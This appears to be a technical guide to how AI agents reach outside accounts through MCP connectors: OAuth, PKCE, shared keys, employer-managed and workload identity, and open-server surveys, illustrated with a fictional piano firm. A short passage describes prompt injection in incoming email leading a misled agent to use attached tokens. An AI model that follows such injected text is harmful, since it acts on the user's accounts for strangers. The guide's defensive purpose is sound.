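# Connector credentials for AI agents: keyless integrations, credential prompts and account access

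## How an AI agent gets into an outside account

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often several in a row without a person acting in between. A tool is a single operation, such as "search mail" or "delete file". Agents get their tools for mailboxes, calendars, file stores and customer databases from connectors. A connector is the software link through which an agent reads from or acts in an outside service. The outside service that holds the user's account and data, such as an email provider, is called the upstream service, and it rejects any request made without a credential.

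A credential is anything that a service accepts as proof that a caller may have access. Passwords are credentials, and so are session cookies, which a browser keeps after a sign-in so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. An API key is a fixed secret string that a program sends with each request, and it usually works until someone deletes it. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application instead gets an access token, which gives it access to the account, usually for a short time, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Tokens have scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or sending mail. A connector labeled "no key required" may well use such tokens, since the label means only that the user doesn't have to type in a key.

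Most agents find and call connectors' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic, which makes Claude, donated MCP in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, according to MCP's own blog. An MCP server is a program that offers the tools, and an MCP client is a program that calls them. The client is part of the application the user types into, such as Claude or ChatGPT. The server can run on a remote machine or on the user's laptop. Either the upstream service or a separate company may operate it, which greatly affects who ends up with access to the account.

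By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Downloads include repeat installs, so they are a poor measure of the number of users. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory.

The running example is Okafor Pianos, a fictional firm of five people that tunes and repairs pianos. Ngozi Okafor owns it, Martin runs the office, and three tuners spend most of the week on the road. Each person has a mailbox and a calendar with the same email provider, which also stores the firm's files. A different company stores the customer records, which contain addresses, payment history and, for many customers, a note on where to find the spare key. Ngozi wants one AI assistant connected to the mail, the calendars, the files and the customer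 records.

### One request, from the message to the mailbox and back

Suppose Martin has already connected his mail, and a separate company runs the connector's MCP server. He types "find last week's invoice in my mail".

| Hop | What happens | Credential in use, and who holds it | Does the model see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Martin to the assistant | The application gives the model his message and a list of available tools | His sign-in to the assistant, which his browser holds | No |
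| 2. Model to MCP client | The model writes out a tool call: search mail, "invoice", last week's dates | None | There is none to see |
| 3. MCP client to MCP server | The client sends the call | An access token for the MCP server; the client holds it, with any refresh token | Normally no |
| 4. MCP server to email provider | The server searches Martin's mailbox | A different access token, for the mailbox; the MCP server's operator holds it | No, if the operator follows the MCP rules |
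| 5. Email provider back to the model | The matching messages return by the same route and the model writes its answer | None | It sees the messages themselves |

A model sees a credential only when the credential's text enters its context, the text from which it produces its next output. The model writes tool calls, and ordinary software sends them. In a sample call that Model Context Protocol published with the July 2026 revision, the body contains the tool's name ("search"), the query ("otters") and a few details about the client program, but no credential. The token travels in a separate line of the request, the authorization header. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires the client to put it there on every request.

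Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, the specification page on requests for user input, prohibits passing credentials for a third-party service, such as the mailbox token at hop 4, through the MCP client. The design it describes also keeps them out of the model's context. The token at hop 3 is less protected. Clients must store it securely, but how far it stays from the model depends on how developers built the application. Anthropic says its Managed Agents service keeps the OAuth tokens in a vault, and a proxy fetches the right one and makes the call. The harness, the software that runs the model and routes its tool calls, never receives them. Other assistants may work differently.

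The separation fails if a user pastes an API key into the chat, because the model then reads the key. It can also fail with local servers. Some local servers exchange messages with the client over STDIO, a direct channel between two programs on one machine. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, these servers should skip the OAuth flow and take their credentials from the environment, the set of values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. An agent with permission to run commands on that machine may be able to read the key there. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a way to avoid this for Managed Agents, in which the agent's environment contains only a placeholder and the real secret replaces it as the request leaves.

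At hop 5 the model reads text that strangers wrote. Anyone can email Martin, and an email can contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent reading it follows it as an instruction. Hiding the token from the model gives little protection here, because the client attaches the token to whatever call the model writes, so a misled agent can use the token without knowing it.

### How the client gets its first token

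The first time Martin asks for anything, the client has no token to send at hop 3. OAuth has a procedure for this, with three roles besides the user. The MCP client is the OAuth client. The MCP server is the "resource server", which checks tokens and guards the tools. The authorization server signs the user in and issues the tokens, and it may belong to the MCP server's operator or to a separate identity company. The sequence in the July 2026 rules, as Model Context Protocol sets it out, runs like this:

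1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses with status code 401, "Unauthorized". The refusal includes the address of a description file and, ideally, the scopes that the call needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client fetches the file, which names the authorization server. It then fetches a second file from the authorization server, with the addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens.
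3. The client identifies itself with a client ID. In the most common case the ID is a web address where the client's developers publish the program's name and the return addresses it uses. The authorization server fetches that document and checks it.
4. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Martin signs in and gets a consent screen, the page on which he approves the application's access and the scopes it asks for. He types his password into the authorization server's own page, so neither the client nor the model receives it.
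5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client's return address with a one-time code. It should also send its own identifier. If it does, the client compares this with the identifier it recorded before step 4, and rejects the reply if the two differ.
6. The client sends the code straight to the authorization server and receives an access token, sometimes with a refresh token.
7. The client repeats the original call with the access token attached. The MCP server checks the token and runs the tool.

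The user sees little of this process. Anthropic says that in Claude, a "Connect" card appears in the conversation, the user signs in through a pop-up window, and Claude then retries the same tool call with the new token.

A connection can work in one assistant and fail in another because products handle some details differently. The description file at step 2 may list several authorization servers. Claude uses only the first, according to Anthropic's guide for connector developers, while ChatGPT tries each of them, according to OpenAI's *Authentication*. At step 3, a client may also use an ID that its developers arranged in advance with the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* puts this option first where it exists. As a last resort, the client can ask the user to type in the client's details.

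The token check at step 7 is an important safeguard. OpenAI tells developers to treat every arriving token as untrusted and to verify its signature, issuer, expiry date, scopes and audience, which is the server the token was issued for. To make the audience check possible, the client includes the MCP server's address in its requests at steps 4 and 6, and the authorization server copies the address into the token. A dishonest operator of Okafor Pianos' calendar connector then can't use a token issued for that connector to get into the customer-records connector. This only works if the authorization server supports the feature, and according to the Model Context Protocol, some don't. Clients must send the address even when the server doesn't support it.

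Martin's approval at step 4 can last much longer than the first access token. According to Anthropic, Claude renews a token without any action from the user when a call returns a 401, or up to five minutes before the stored expiry time. Renewal requires a refresh token, which the authorization server may decline to issue. If a later call needs a scope the token lacks, the server returns a 403 with a list of the required scopes. The client should then send the user back for a new approval, requesting the old and new scopes together to keep the earlier permissions.

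Besides OAuth, Anthropic lists two other ways to connect Claude to a remote server. In the first, an organisation's Owner can enter one API key or token, which Claude sends with every member's calls. This is a test feature, open to a limited set of organisations. In the second, the server needs no authentication and accepts requests from anyone who has its address.

### How PKCE ties the code to the program that asked for it

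The one-time code at step 5 passes through the browser, where another program may be able to intercept it, for example by listening at the return address on the same computer. Many client programs have no secret to prove their identity. Without a further check, anyone who obtained such a client's code could exchange it for the token at the authorization server.

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) closes this gap with a secret that lasts for one sign-in. Before step 4 the client makes up a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it to itself. It then computes a second string, the challenge:

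challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any input into a fixed-length output, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from that output to a long random input. BASE64URL only rewrites the output in characters that are safe in a web address. The client sends the challenge at step 4, and the authorization server stores it with the code it issues. At step 6 the client sends the code and the verifier. The server hashes the verifier, compares the result with the stored challenge, and issues a token only if they match, so someone who has copied both the code and the challenge still can't get a token without the verifier.

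Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires MCP clients to use PKCE and to stop the sign-in if the authorization server's description file does not list support for it. PKCE confirms that the program collecting the token is the one that started the sign-in, but does not check whether that program is legitimate. If a user approves a request from an impostor, the impostor gets a valid token because it started the sign-in and has the right verifier.

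### Why there are often two authorizations in a row

The steps so far get the assistant into the MCP server. If the email provider runs that server itself, they may be all that Martin has to approve. If another company runs it, that company does not yet have access to his mailbox. Model Context Protocol's *URL mode elicitation*, the proposal that led to the present arrangement, noted that the authorization rules covered the link from client to server but not the link from server to third party.

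The MCP server therefore needs its own authorization, which it gets by acting as an OAuth client towards the email provider. Model Context Protocol describes the steps. Martin's assistant calls the mail tool, and the server replies that it needs something from the user and supplies a web address. The assistant shows Martin which site the address belongs to and asks whether to open it. His browser goes first to the MCP server's site, which should confirm that the person who opened the page is the user who made the request. It then goes to the email provider, where he signs in and approves. The provider sends the one-time code to the MCP server. The server exchanges the code for tokens, which it stores under Martin's identity and never passes to the assistant. It uses them when the assistant retries the call.

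A developer could skip the second round of authorization by forwarding the client's token to the email provider. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids this practice, which it calls "token passthrough", and requires a separate token issued by the upstream service's own authorization server. If several services accepted the same token, any one of them could misuse it at the others.

The two consent screens may look much alike to Martin, but they grant different things. Approving the first lets the assistant use the connector, while approving the second gives the connector's operator access to his mailbox. The second screen should therefore show the operator's name, and its scopes limit what can be done with his mail. The operator then holds the token that opens the mailbox, though Martin may have seen the company's name only once, in a pop-up. Deleting the connector from the assistant removes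 the assistant's token but does not necessarily cancel the operator's.

The number of authorizations also grows quickly. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, notes that a typical deployment may involve several clients, servers and authorization servers, with further services behind them. Suppose Ngozi picks four connectors, one each for mail, calendar, files and customer records, all run by outside companies, and each of the five people signs in to all of them. At two authorizations per connector for each person, the firm would have 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 separate authorizations. Using a single connector for everything at the email provider would halve the number.

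### How the MCP authorization rules developed

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no rules for authentication or authorization, and developers could agree on their own methods (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The revision of 26 March 2025 added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The revision of 18 June 2025 gave MCP servers the role of resource server and required clients to name the server for which they want a token, to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The revision of 25 November 2025 added client IDs in the form of web addresses, approval of scopes in stages, and the browser route for the second authorization (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The current revision, of 28 July 2026, requires clients to check the authorization server's identifier at step 5 whenever one is present and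 bars them from reusing their registration details at a different authorization server. It also deprecates dynamic registration, an older method in which a client registers itself automatically with each authorization server (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Tabata points out that none of the ideas behind the 2026 changes was new to OAuth.

Connectors already in use do not change when a new revision comes out. In January 2026, the June 2025 version was still more widely implemented than the November one, according to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026). Anthropic's *Building custom connectors* lists Claude's support for the three sets of authorization rules from 2025. When the July 2026 revision appeared, Anthropic wrote that Claude's products would support it "soon". Deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration will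 remain until at least July 2027. Authorization is still optional in MCP. A connector that Okafor Pianos adds in December 2026 could follow any of the four revisions that include OAuth, or use no authorization at all.

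## Find out what "no key required" means for a connector

Vendors use "no key required" and similar phrases for at least seven arrangements. In one, the connector asks for no credential, while in the other six a credential exists but the user doesn't type it in. The table gives each arrangement a short name, and its fifth column shows whose identity the service can record, which matters when someone later has to work out who read or changed a customer's file.

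| Arrangement | What the user sees | Credential | Who holds it | Identity recorded | Who can end the access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Open server | The connector works as soon as someone adds its address | None for the caller, though the server may have one for a system behind it | Nobody, or the server's operator | No individual user | The operator |
| 2. Sign-in | A sign-in page and a consent screen | Access token, often with a refresh token | The program that requested access | The user | The user, in the service's settings, and often an administrator |
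| 3. Sign-in that creates a key | A sign-in page and a consent screen | An API key that the service creates | The MCP client | The user's account | The user, on the service's API keys page |
| 4. Shared key | Often nothing | One key or token for everybody | The assistant's company or the agent platform | The key's account, whoever is asking | Whoever controls that account |
| 5. Employer-managed access | The connector is ready after the normal work sign-in | A signed statement from the employer's identity system, then an access token | The MCP client | The employee | The employer's identity administrator |
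| 6. Existing local login | A request to run a program or to allow a browser session | A login or session cookie already on the computer | The user's computer | The user | The user, by signing out, or the service's administrator |
| 7. Workload identity | Nothing, once an administrator has set it up | A signed token that lasts minutes, then a short-lived credential | The platform that runs the agent | The agent, or a role in a cloud account | The administrator on either side |

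When a separate company runs the connector, as with Martin's mail, the connector's link to the assistant and its link to the upstream service can use different arrangements, so each link needs its own row of the table.

### Open servers and partly open connectors

An open server answers any program that has its address. Anthropic describes this design as best for public data with a low risk of abuse. Claude doesn't forward users' IP addresses or user IDs to MCP servers, so the operator of an open server can't tell one Claude user from another. But the operator does receive the content of each call. If a tuner uses an open route-planning connector to find the quickest route between six customers' homes, the operator receives those addresses.

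An open server may also hold its own credential. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers that require no credentials from the caller but connect to the system behind them with a stored one, such as an API token. Every caller then gets whatever access that credential allows.

Some connectors are open for certain tools and ask for a sign-in at others. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* gives the example of a shop, where anyone may browse the product catalogue but only a customer may see that customer's orders. It works like this:

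1. The client connects without a token and gets the full list of tools.
2. The model calls the catalogue tool, and the server answers.
3. The model calls the order tool. The server refuses with a 401, and Claude shows the Connect card.
4. The user signs in, and Claude repeats the call with the new token.

From then on, Claude attaches the token to every request to that server, including catalogue searches, so the shop can link those searches to the customer as well.

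A connector that works without a sign-in may require one later, when the user tries a different tool. The request can be legitimate, but approving it grants new access, so it deserves the same attention as any other access request. It may also cover more permissions than the tool needs. If the server refuses a tool call without listing the required scopes, Claude requests every scope the server advertises, which Anthropic warns can produce an over-broad consent prompt.

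Developers sometimes get step 3 wrong by sending the refusal as an ordinary tool result. Claude then passes the text to the model, and the user sees something like "please sign in" in the chat, with no Connect button.

A person adding a custom connector to Claude can see whether and when it will require sign-in. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* lists three settings: "Sign in now", "Sign in when needed" and "No sign in". "Sign in when needed" fits a partly open connector. Claude fills in the settings it has detected, and the person can change them.

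### A sign-in instead of a key, or a sign-in that makes one

Paddle, a billing company, advertises its live connector as having "no API key to manage". Customers previously created a key in Paddle and pasted it into the assistant's configuration, but now the assistant opens a browser where the customer signs in and approves. By default, the connector can then read whatever the customer's role in Paddle permits. That could include every transaction if the customer owns the business, but may be far less if they are a junior employee with a narrow role. The customer can view and change these permissions in Paddle's dashboard after connecting.

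Paddle's live connector still accepts API keys for automated systems where nobody is present to sign in, and its test version accepts only keys. A vendor that advertises "no key" may therefore allow connections both with and without a key on the same account.

Migma, whose connector can send email from a customer's account, uses a sign-in to issue the client an API key. After signing in, the user reviews and approves the scopes, and the key is limited to those scopes. The consent page highlights the permission to send mail when the client asks for it.

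The Paddle and Migma sign-ins look almost the same to the user but have different results. Migma generates an API key and lists it under Settings → Developers → API Keys, a page that someone who has never typed in a key has little reason to open. It's worth checking both the service's list of connected applications and its list of API keys after approving any connector described as keyless.

### One key for everybody

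With a shared key, "no key required" is true for everyone except the person who entered the key. In Claude, for example, an Owner can enter one key for a whole organisation. Anthropic tells developers to treat this key as the organisation's credential and not to use it to identify the person calling. Members get the key's permissions instead of their own. Anthropic advises organisations to use a key limited to what members should access.

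If Ngozi creates a key for the customer records while signed in as the owner, a tuner who normally sees only the day's appointments can ask the assistant for payment histories. If he does, the customer-records company will log the request under the key's account, with nothing about him.

In Anthropic's developer portal, a connector's developer can enter a single key that Claude sends for every organisation using the connector. The service then can't tell from the key which person or firm is using it. This may be adequate for public reference data, but a service that keeps separate private accounts needs another way to tell its customers apart.

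Microsoft's Power Platform has a version of the shared key for people who build agents for their colleagues. An agent can run on credentials its maker has stored, or each user can sign in. Microsoft enables both options by default. If an administrator turns off the maker's option, all tools for all agents in that environment switch at once to the users' own credentials. Microsoft warns administrators to prepare people for the change. An agent that has worked without a sign-in will start to require one, and its users may have less access than the maker did.

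A shared client secret is different, although the settings page may look similar. A developer can give Anthropic a client ID and secret that identify Claude to the connector's authorization server. Every user still has to sign in and approve access, so the secret alone doesn't open anyone's account.

### Access through the employer's identity system

Many employers use an identity provider, a service such as Okta through which staff sign in to all their work applications. IETF's *ID Token Authz Grant* (2025), a draft internet standard, points out that the identity provider doesn't see the connection when an employee links one application to another with ordinary OAuth. An administrator can therefore disable the employee's work login without knowing that an assistant still has a token for a project tracker.

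Enterprise-managed authorization is an optional extension to MCP that puts the identity provider in charge of the connection. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the exchange:

1. The employee signs in to the assistant through the identity provider. The provider returns an ID token, a signed statement of who the employee is, and the client stores it.
2. The client sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for a second signed statement, which it can use to get into a particular connector. The standard calls this second statement an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG.
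3. The identity provider applies the administrator's policy, which may depend on the employee's group or role. If the policy doesn't allow the connector, the client gets an error and the exchange stops.
4. Otherwise the client receives the ID-JAG and sends it to the connector's authorization server.
5. The authorization server validates the ID-JAG and finds the employee's account. It should match on a stable identifier first and use the email address only for accounts that predate the arrangement.
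6. The authorization server issues an access token, and the client calls the connector's tools with it.

Validation at step 5 covers the signature, issuer, audience, expiry time and subject (the employee). Anthropic also requires the authorization server to keep a list of trusted identity providers for each customer. A valid signature proves only that some identity provider made the statement, so without the list, one customer's identity provider could vouch for another customer's staff.

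The token at step 6 belongs to the MCP server. If the upstream service runs that server itself, as Atlassian does for its Rovo connector, no further authorization is needed, and the service sets the token's scopes. If another company runs the server, the server needs its own authorization to access the upstream account.

The employee sees none of this. Exa, a search company, says its version has no Exa sign-in screen, no consent prompt and no API keys to share. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026) points out that users used to choose the account, workspace and scopes on the consent screen. WorkOS sells sign-in software to developers, so it has a commercial interest in the change, but the point is fair. Administrators now make those choices, so an employee who wants to know what the assistant can do will have to ask them. According to Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your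 entire organization*, administrators pick which roles get each connector and which permissions Claude may request, and they can narrow the permissions further for a single role.

Sources differ on how quickly access ends. Model Context Protocol describes revocation at the identity provider as immediate across all clients, but Anthropic's help page says existing sessions end when the connector's access token expires or is revoked. Most likely, the identity provider stops new tokens at once, while tokens already issued work until they expire. If an employee's token is valid for an hour and Claude renewed it at 9:55, disabling the employee's login at 10:00 could leave access open until 10:55. With a 24-hour token, access could last until 9:55 the next morning.

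Employees don't have to sign in again each time a one-hour access token expires, because Claude keeps a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider and uses it to get a new ID-JAG whenever it needs one.

Another setting to check is whether an administrator has left ordinary browser sign-in on as a fallback. With the fallback on, Claude tries the managed route first and asks the employee to sign in individually if that fails. This keeps people working while someone fixes the identity provider, but it leaves open a route that the employer doesn't manage. Administrators can close that route by requiring the connector to use only the identity provider.

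Anthropic made the feature generally available on 24 August 2026 for its Team and Enterprise plans, according to WorkOS. Okta was then the only supported identity provider, and ten services had connectors that worked with it, including Slack, Notion and Atlassian. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, had a preview of the feature from June. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a variant in which Claude signs the statement itself, so organisations without Okta may also see silent connections.

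### A login already on the computer

A connector that runs on the user's own computer may use a login already stored there. Microsoft's local MCP server for Azure, its cloud service, uses the developer's existing Azure credentials, which may come from an earlier sign-in with `az login`. The developer's role in Azure limits what the connector can do, so an administrator of the whole cloud account gives it far more access than a colleague with read-only access does. Microsoft intends the local server only for developers inside an organisation.

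A browser session can give an agent access to many more accounts at once. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* explains how a developer can attach an agent to a running copy of Chrome. The developer switches on remote debugging, changes one setting in the connector, and clicks Allow when Chrome asks. The agent can then work on pages where the developer has already signed in. The feature exists because agents often fail when they try to sign in themselves.

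That one click gives the agent access to all data in the browser profile, including open tabs and cookies. Through the cookies, the agent can use every account signed in under that profile. An agent that Martin attaches to fix an invoice page could also reach the firm's bank account if he has it open in another tab. Google says the connector runs locally and doesn't send browser data or session tokens to Google. However, the results of tool calls still go to the model, which may run on another company's servers. Using a separate browser profile, signed in only to the account the task needs, greatly reduces the exposure.

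With a local connector, the user approves running a program and may never see a list of scopes. According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), the November 2025 MCP rules require clients to get explicit consent before installing or running a local server and to display the exact command. A user who can read the command learns which program will start, but may learn little about which logins the program will find.

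### What cloud engineers mean by keyless

Engineers use "keyless" in a narrower sense. A workload is a program that runs under its own identity, with no person signed in. Traditionally, an administrator created a key and stored it where the program could read it. With workload identity, the platform running the program issues a signed token that identifies the program, and the receiving system exchanges the token for temporary access.

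Anthropic offers keyless connections for Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack channels and is in public beta. Anthropic's *Connect an AWS role* describes the setup for Amazon's cloud, AWS. The customer's administrator creates an AWS role, a set of permissions that an approved outsider can take on. When Claude needs the role, Anthropic issues an identity token that is valid for 10 minutes and names the customer's organisation, the agent and the destination. AWS exchanges the token for credentials that last one hour. A proxy at Anthropic uses the credentials to sign Claude's requests, and the model receives neither the token nor the credentials.

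Anthropic says "there is no key of yours to rotate or leak". Security now depends on Anthropic's signing keys and on a rule that the customer must write correctly. Tokens for all Claude Tag organisations come from the same issuer, and those for AWS also share the same audience. A role that checked only the signature, issuer, audience and expiry time would accept a token from another organisation's Claude, so the rule must also check the subject, which names the organisation and the agent.

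An acceptable subject check either accepts any token that begins with the organisation's prefix, which admits every agent in the organisation, or, more strictly, lists only specific agents. Anthropic doesn't review the customer's rule, although its console can check a pasted copy against the expected format. The list of AWS addresses that Claude may call initially covers every AWS service, and an administrator has to narrow it. The role's permissions apply whether or not the list is narrowed.

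AWS logs the sign-in under the role, with an ID for the Claude session. An agent in this system is Claude's identity in one Slack channel, so an investigator would have to check Slack to find out who made the request. Removing the connection in Claude's console takes effect within about a minute, but credentials from an earlier sign-in stay valid in AWS for up to an hour unless the AWS administrator revokes the role's active sessions.

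### How common open servers are

In May 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, reported on the authentication of 7,973 live servers:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, for traces typical of MCP. After removing duplicates with the same IP address and port, they had 28,715 candidates. Their program then sent each candidate the opening message of an MCP conversation and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these and found one false positive, so nearly all of them were probably MCP servers.

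The survey counts addresses, and one service can have several, so the true shares of services could be higher or lower than the table's. When the researchers later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers by hand, they set aside 387 (35%) as redundant and another 32 because they turned out to require no authentication. If duplicates are as common among the open servers, there are far fewer than 3,233 distinct open services. Partly open connectors may also have been counted in the first row, because they answer the opening message without a token.

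The total also depends on who scans and when. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026, four days after data collection began, and had more than 21,000 servers in its data by 6 May. Neither count includes servers on private networks or people's laptops. The survey also covers many times more servers than Claude's directory, which lists about 950, so 40.55% is a poor guide to the chance that a directory connector is open.

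Zhou and colleagues also looked at a random sample of the open servers but didn't give its size. Most were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to contain sensitive data. One belonged to a customer-records system. Its owner had meant it for internal use and had left out authentication by mistake, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the problem, which now has the vulnerability number CVE-2025-61510.

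A caller couldn't have told from the connection alone that this server was open by mistake. A firm that commissions or runs a connector should try connecting to its address from outside, without a credential, before putting real records behind it. A sign-in page doesn't prove that a server is secure, since the same researchers found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested.

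### Keyless against a pasted key

If the permissions are the same, a sign-in is nearly always safer than a pasted key. The user has no long-lived key to leave in a chat, an email or a settings file. Each person has a separate grant, so one person can leave without everyone else needing a new key. Logs can also record who did what.

The alternative can be quite bad. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, Bil Harmer, security chief of the database company Supabase, says that before employer-managed access, a user of the company's connector had to be an owner of the organisation, or the team had to "hand out Personal Access Tokens to everyone". His account appears in a product announcement, but it is easy to believe. Giving everyone a token leaves a team with as many long-lived secrets as members, and someone has to find and delete the right one whenever a person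 leaves.

The permissions often differ, though. Someone creating a key may be able to restrict it to one job, such as reading invoices. A sign-in may start with everything the user's role allows, as Paddle's does, and a browser session gives access to every account in the profile. In such cases, the pasted key is easier to steal but gives a thief less access. I expect most small firms would be better off using the sign-in and reducing its permissions, if the service allows it.

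 Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen token is useful, but they do nothing about a misled agent, which doesn't need to steal one.

### Questions that identify the arrangement

Anyone about to rely on the connector can ask these questions. They work best when asked about the most sensitive tool the person intends to use, since the connector may not require a key for the others. If a separate company runs the connector, the questions apply once to each link in the chain between the agent and the service.

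1. **Does it run on your own computer and reach private data without a new sign-in?** If nobody has put a key in its settings, it is using an existing local login.
2. **Did you sign in and approve access for this connector?** Then look at the service's API keys page. A new entry means the sign-in created a key. Otherwise it's an ordinary sign-in.
3. **If you didn't sign in, would a stranger get the same results?** Try a harmless request from an account outside the organisation. If it works, the server is open or the vendor uses one key for all its customers, and the vendor should be able to tell you which. If the results include private records, stop using the connector and report it.
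4. **If a stranger can't get in, whose name is in the service's log after a test request?** Your own name points to employer-managed access. The same account for every colleague points to a shared key, and an agent or a cloud role points to workload identity.

Ngozi goes through the connectors at Okafor Pianos. Martin approved the mail connector twice, once for the assistant and once for the company that runs it, and no new key has appeared at the email provider. Both links are ordinary sign-ins. The calendar and file connectors also use ordinary sign-ins, and each of the five people is signed in separately.

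One of the tuners has added a connector that looks up a piano's age from its serial number. He was never prompted to sign in, and Ngozi's sister, who has nothing to do with the firm, gets the same answers from it. The vendor confirms that the server is open. Ngozi lets him keep the connector as long as he sends serial numbers without customers' names or addresses.

Martin has also attached an agent to his browser to fill in a supplier's order form. The agent uses an existing local login, and the same browser profile is signed in to the firm's bank, so he moves the supplier's site to a separate profile. The firm has no identity provider or cloud roles, and the logs contain no sign of employer-managed access or workload identity.

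The customer-records connector came with a promise that staff would need no keys, and none of the tuners has signed in to it. It uses a key from Ngozi's own account, which she pasted in on the day she set up the assistant. When one of the tuners runs a test search, it appears in the log under her name. Strangers can't use the connector, but since that day all five people have been able to read every payment history and every note on where to find a spare key.

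## Choose whose identity the agent uses and where the credential is kept

Ngozi's key for the customer records gives every tuner the same access she has, and every search is logged under her name. To replace the key, she first has to decide whose identity the agent should use, because that determines which credentials the service can issue. Then she can choose between a fixed key and a short-lived token, and find somewhere safe to keep the new credential.

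### The user, a service account, or the agent itself

An agent can act as the user who made the request, through a service account, or under its own identity. A service account belongs to a program or a team, and several agents and scripts may share it. An agent's own identity is an account that nothing else uses, with its own permissions and a named person responsible for it.

| Identity | What the agent can reach | What the service's log shows | When an employee leaves |
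| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user | Often everything the user can reach, unless the scopes are narrower | The user, often with no sign of an agent | Closing the person's account should cut off the agent, along with anything colleagues used it for |
| Shared service account | Whatever the account can reach, whoever is asking | The service account | The agent keeps working, and so does any copy of the credential that the employee took |
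| The agent's own identity | Whatever an administrator gave this agent | The agent, and also the user if the token names both | The agent keeps working but may need a new owner |

Acting as the user suits mail and calendars, where each person already has an account. However, South (2025) warns in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own. If the log shows that Martin deleted a customer record at 2:10 pm, Ngozi can't tell whether he did it himself or the assistant did it after misreading an email.

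An agent that acts as one particular user causes trouble when other people share it. LangChain's *Manage connections*, a guide from a company that makes software for building agents, lists three problems with connecting a shared agent through a personal account. The agent gets that person's full access, the log shows that person's name for everything the agent does, and the agent stops working when the person's access changes. An agent that uses a key can also stop working because of a change to someone's account. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025) notes that many services delete a key along with the account that created it, which breaks whatever depended on the key.

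A service account avoids tying the agent to one person, but it gives everyone who can use the agent the same access. South advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. At Okafor Pianos, the tuners need addresses and Martin needs payment histories. A service account for all five would have to leave out the payment histories, so it would be little use to Martin.

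Giving the agent its own identity works best for jobs that run unattended, such as drafting appointment reminders overnight. This makes the log clearer, but it doesn't limit who can ask the agent for what. The identity also has to be properly removed when it is no longer needed. South distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from deleting its identity, since an agent that has lost only its credentials may still be registered and on access lists.

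Organisations can mix the three. Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, works through a company agent with four MCP servers:

- **Documents:** the agent acts as the employee, so a search should return only what that employee could read anyway.
- **Email:** the agent can only propose a message. After the employee approves it, a separate program sends it with a token for that employee, and the agent never holds a mail token.
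- **Data warehouse:** the agent uses its own identity, because its tasks read a fixed set of tables.
- **Ticketing:** the agent acts as the employee, who has to approve access at the outside company that runs the service.

For Ngozi, the best replacement is probably a separate sign-in to the customer records for each person, if the service offers one. The overnight reminders need only names and appointment dates, so they should have their own account. A small service may not have an account type for agents, but an ordinary service account that only this agent uses works almost as well.

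### What a token records when one agent calls another

An OAuth access token typically identifies a user and a client program. Suppose Martin asks the assistant to chase unpaid invoices, and the assistant hands the search for them to a second agent, called a sub-agent. If the sub-agent uses the assistant's token, the customer-records service receives the same user and client identity as before. The token doesn't show that a sub-agent made the call, or that its job was only to search.

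OAuth's token exchange extension lets a program trade one token for another. The new token can name the user in one field (`sub`) and the agent acting for that user in another (`act`). This is enough for one agent. For longer chains, the standard lets an authorization server list earlier agents inside the `act` field, but doesn't require it, and services must ignore the earlier names when they decide on access. Prakash (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem in *AIP* by arguing that the exchanged token carries no record of the original authorization. An agent also can't narrow a token's permissions itself before passing it on. It has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token, which is difficult when the next agent belongs to another company.

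Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) replaces the single token with a chain of signed blocks. One of the paper's examples works like this:

1. A person's system signs the first block. It allows searching and email, a budget of $5 and up to three hand-offs, and it expires after 30 minutes.
2. The main agent adds a block that hands the task to a research agent. This block allows only searching, cuts the budget to $1 and states the purpose. The main agent signs it with its own key.
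3. The research agent sends the whole chain to the search server. The server checks every signature and rejects the call if any block grants more than the one before it.
4. The research agent adds a final block with a fingerprint of the result and the cost, 3 cents.

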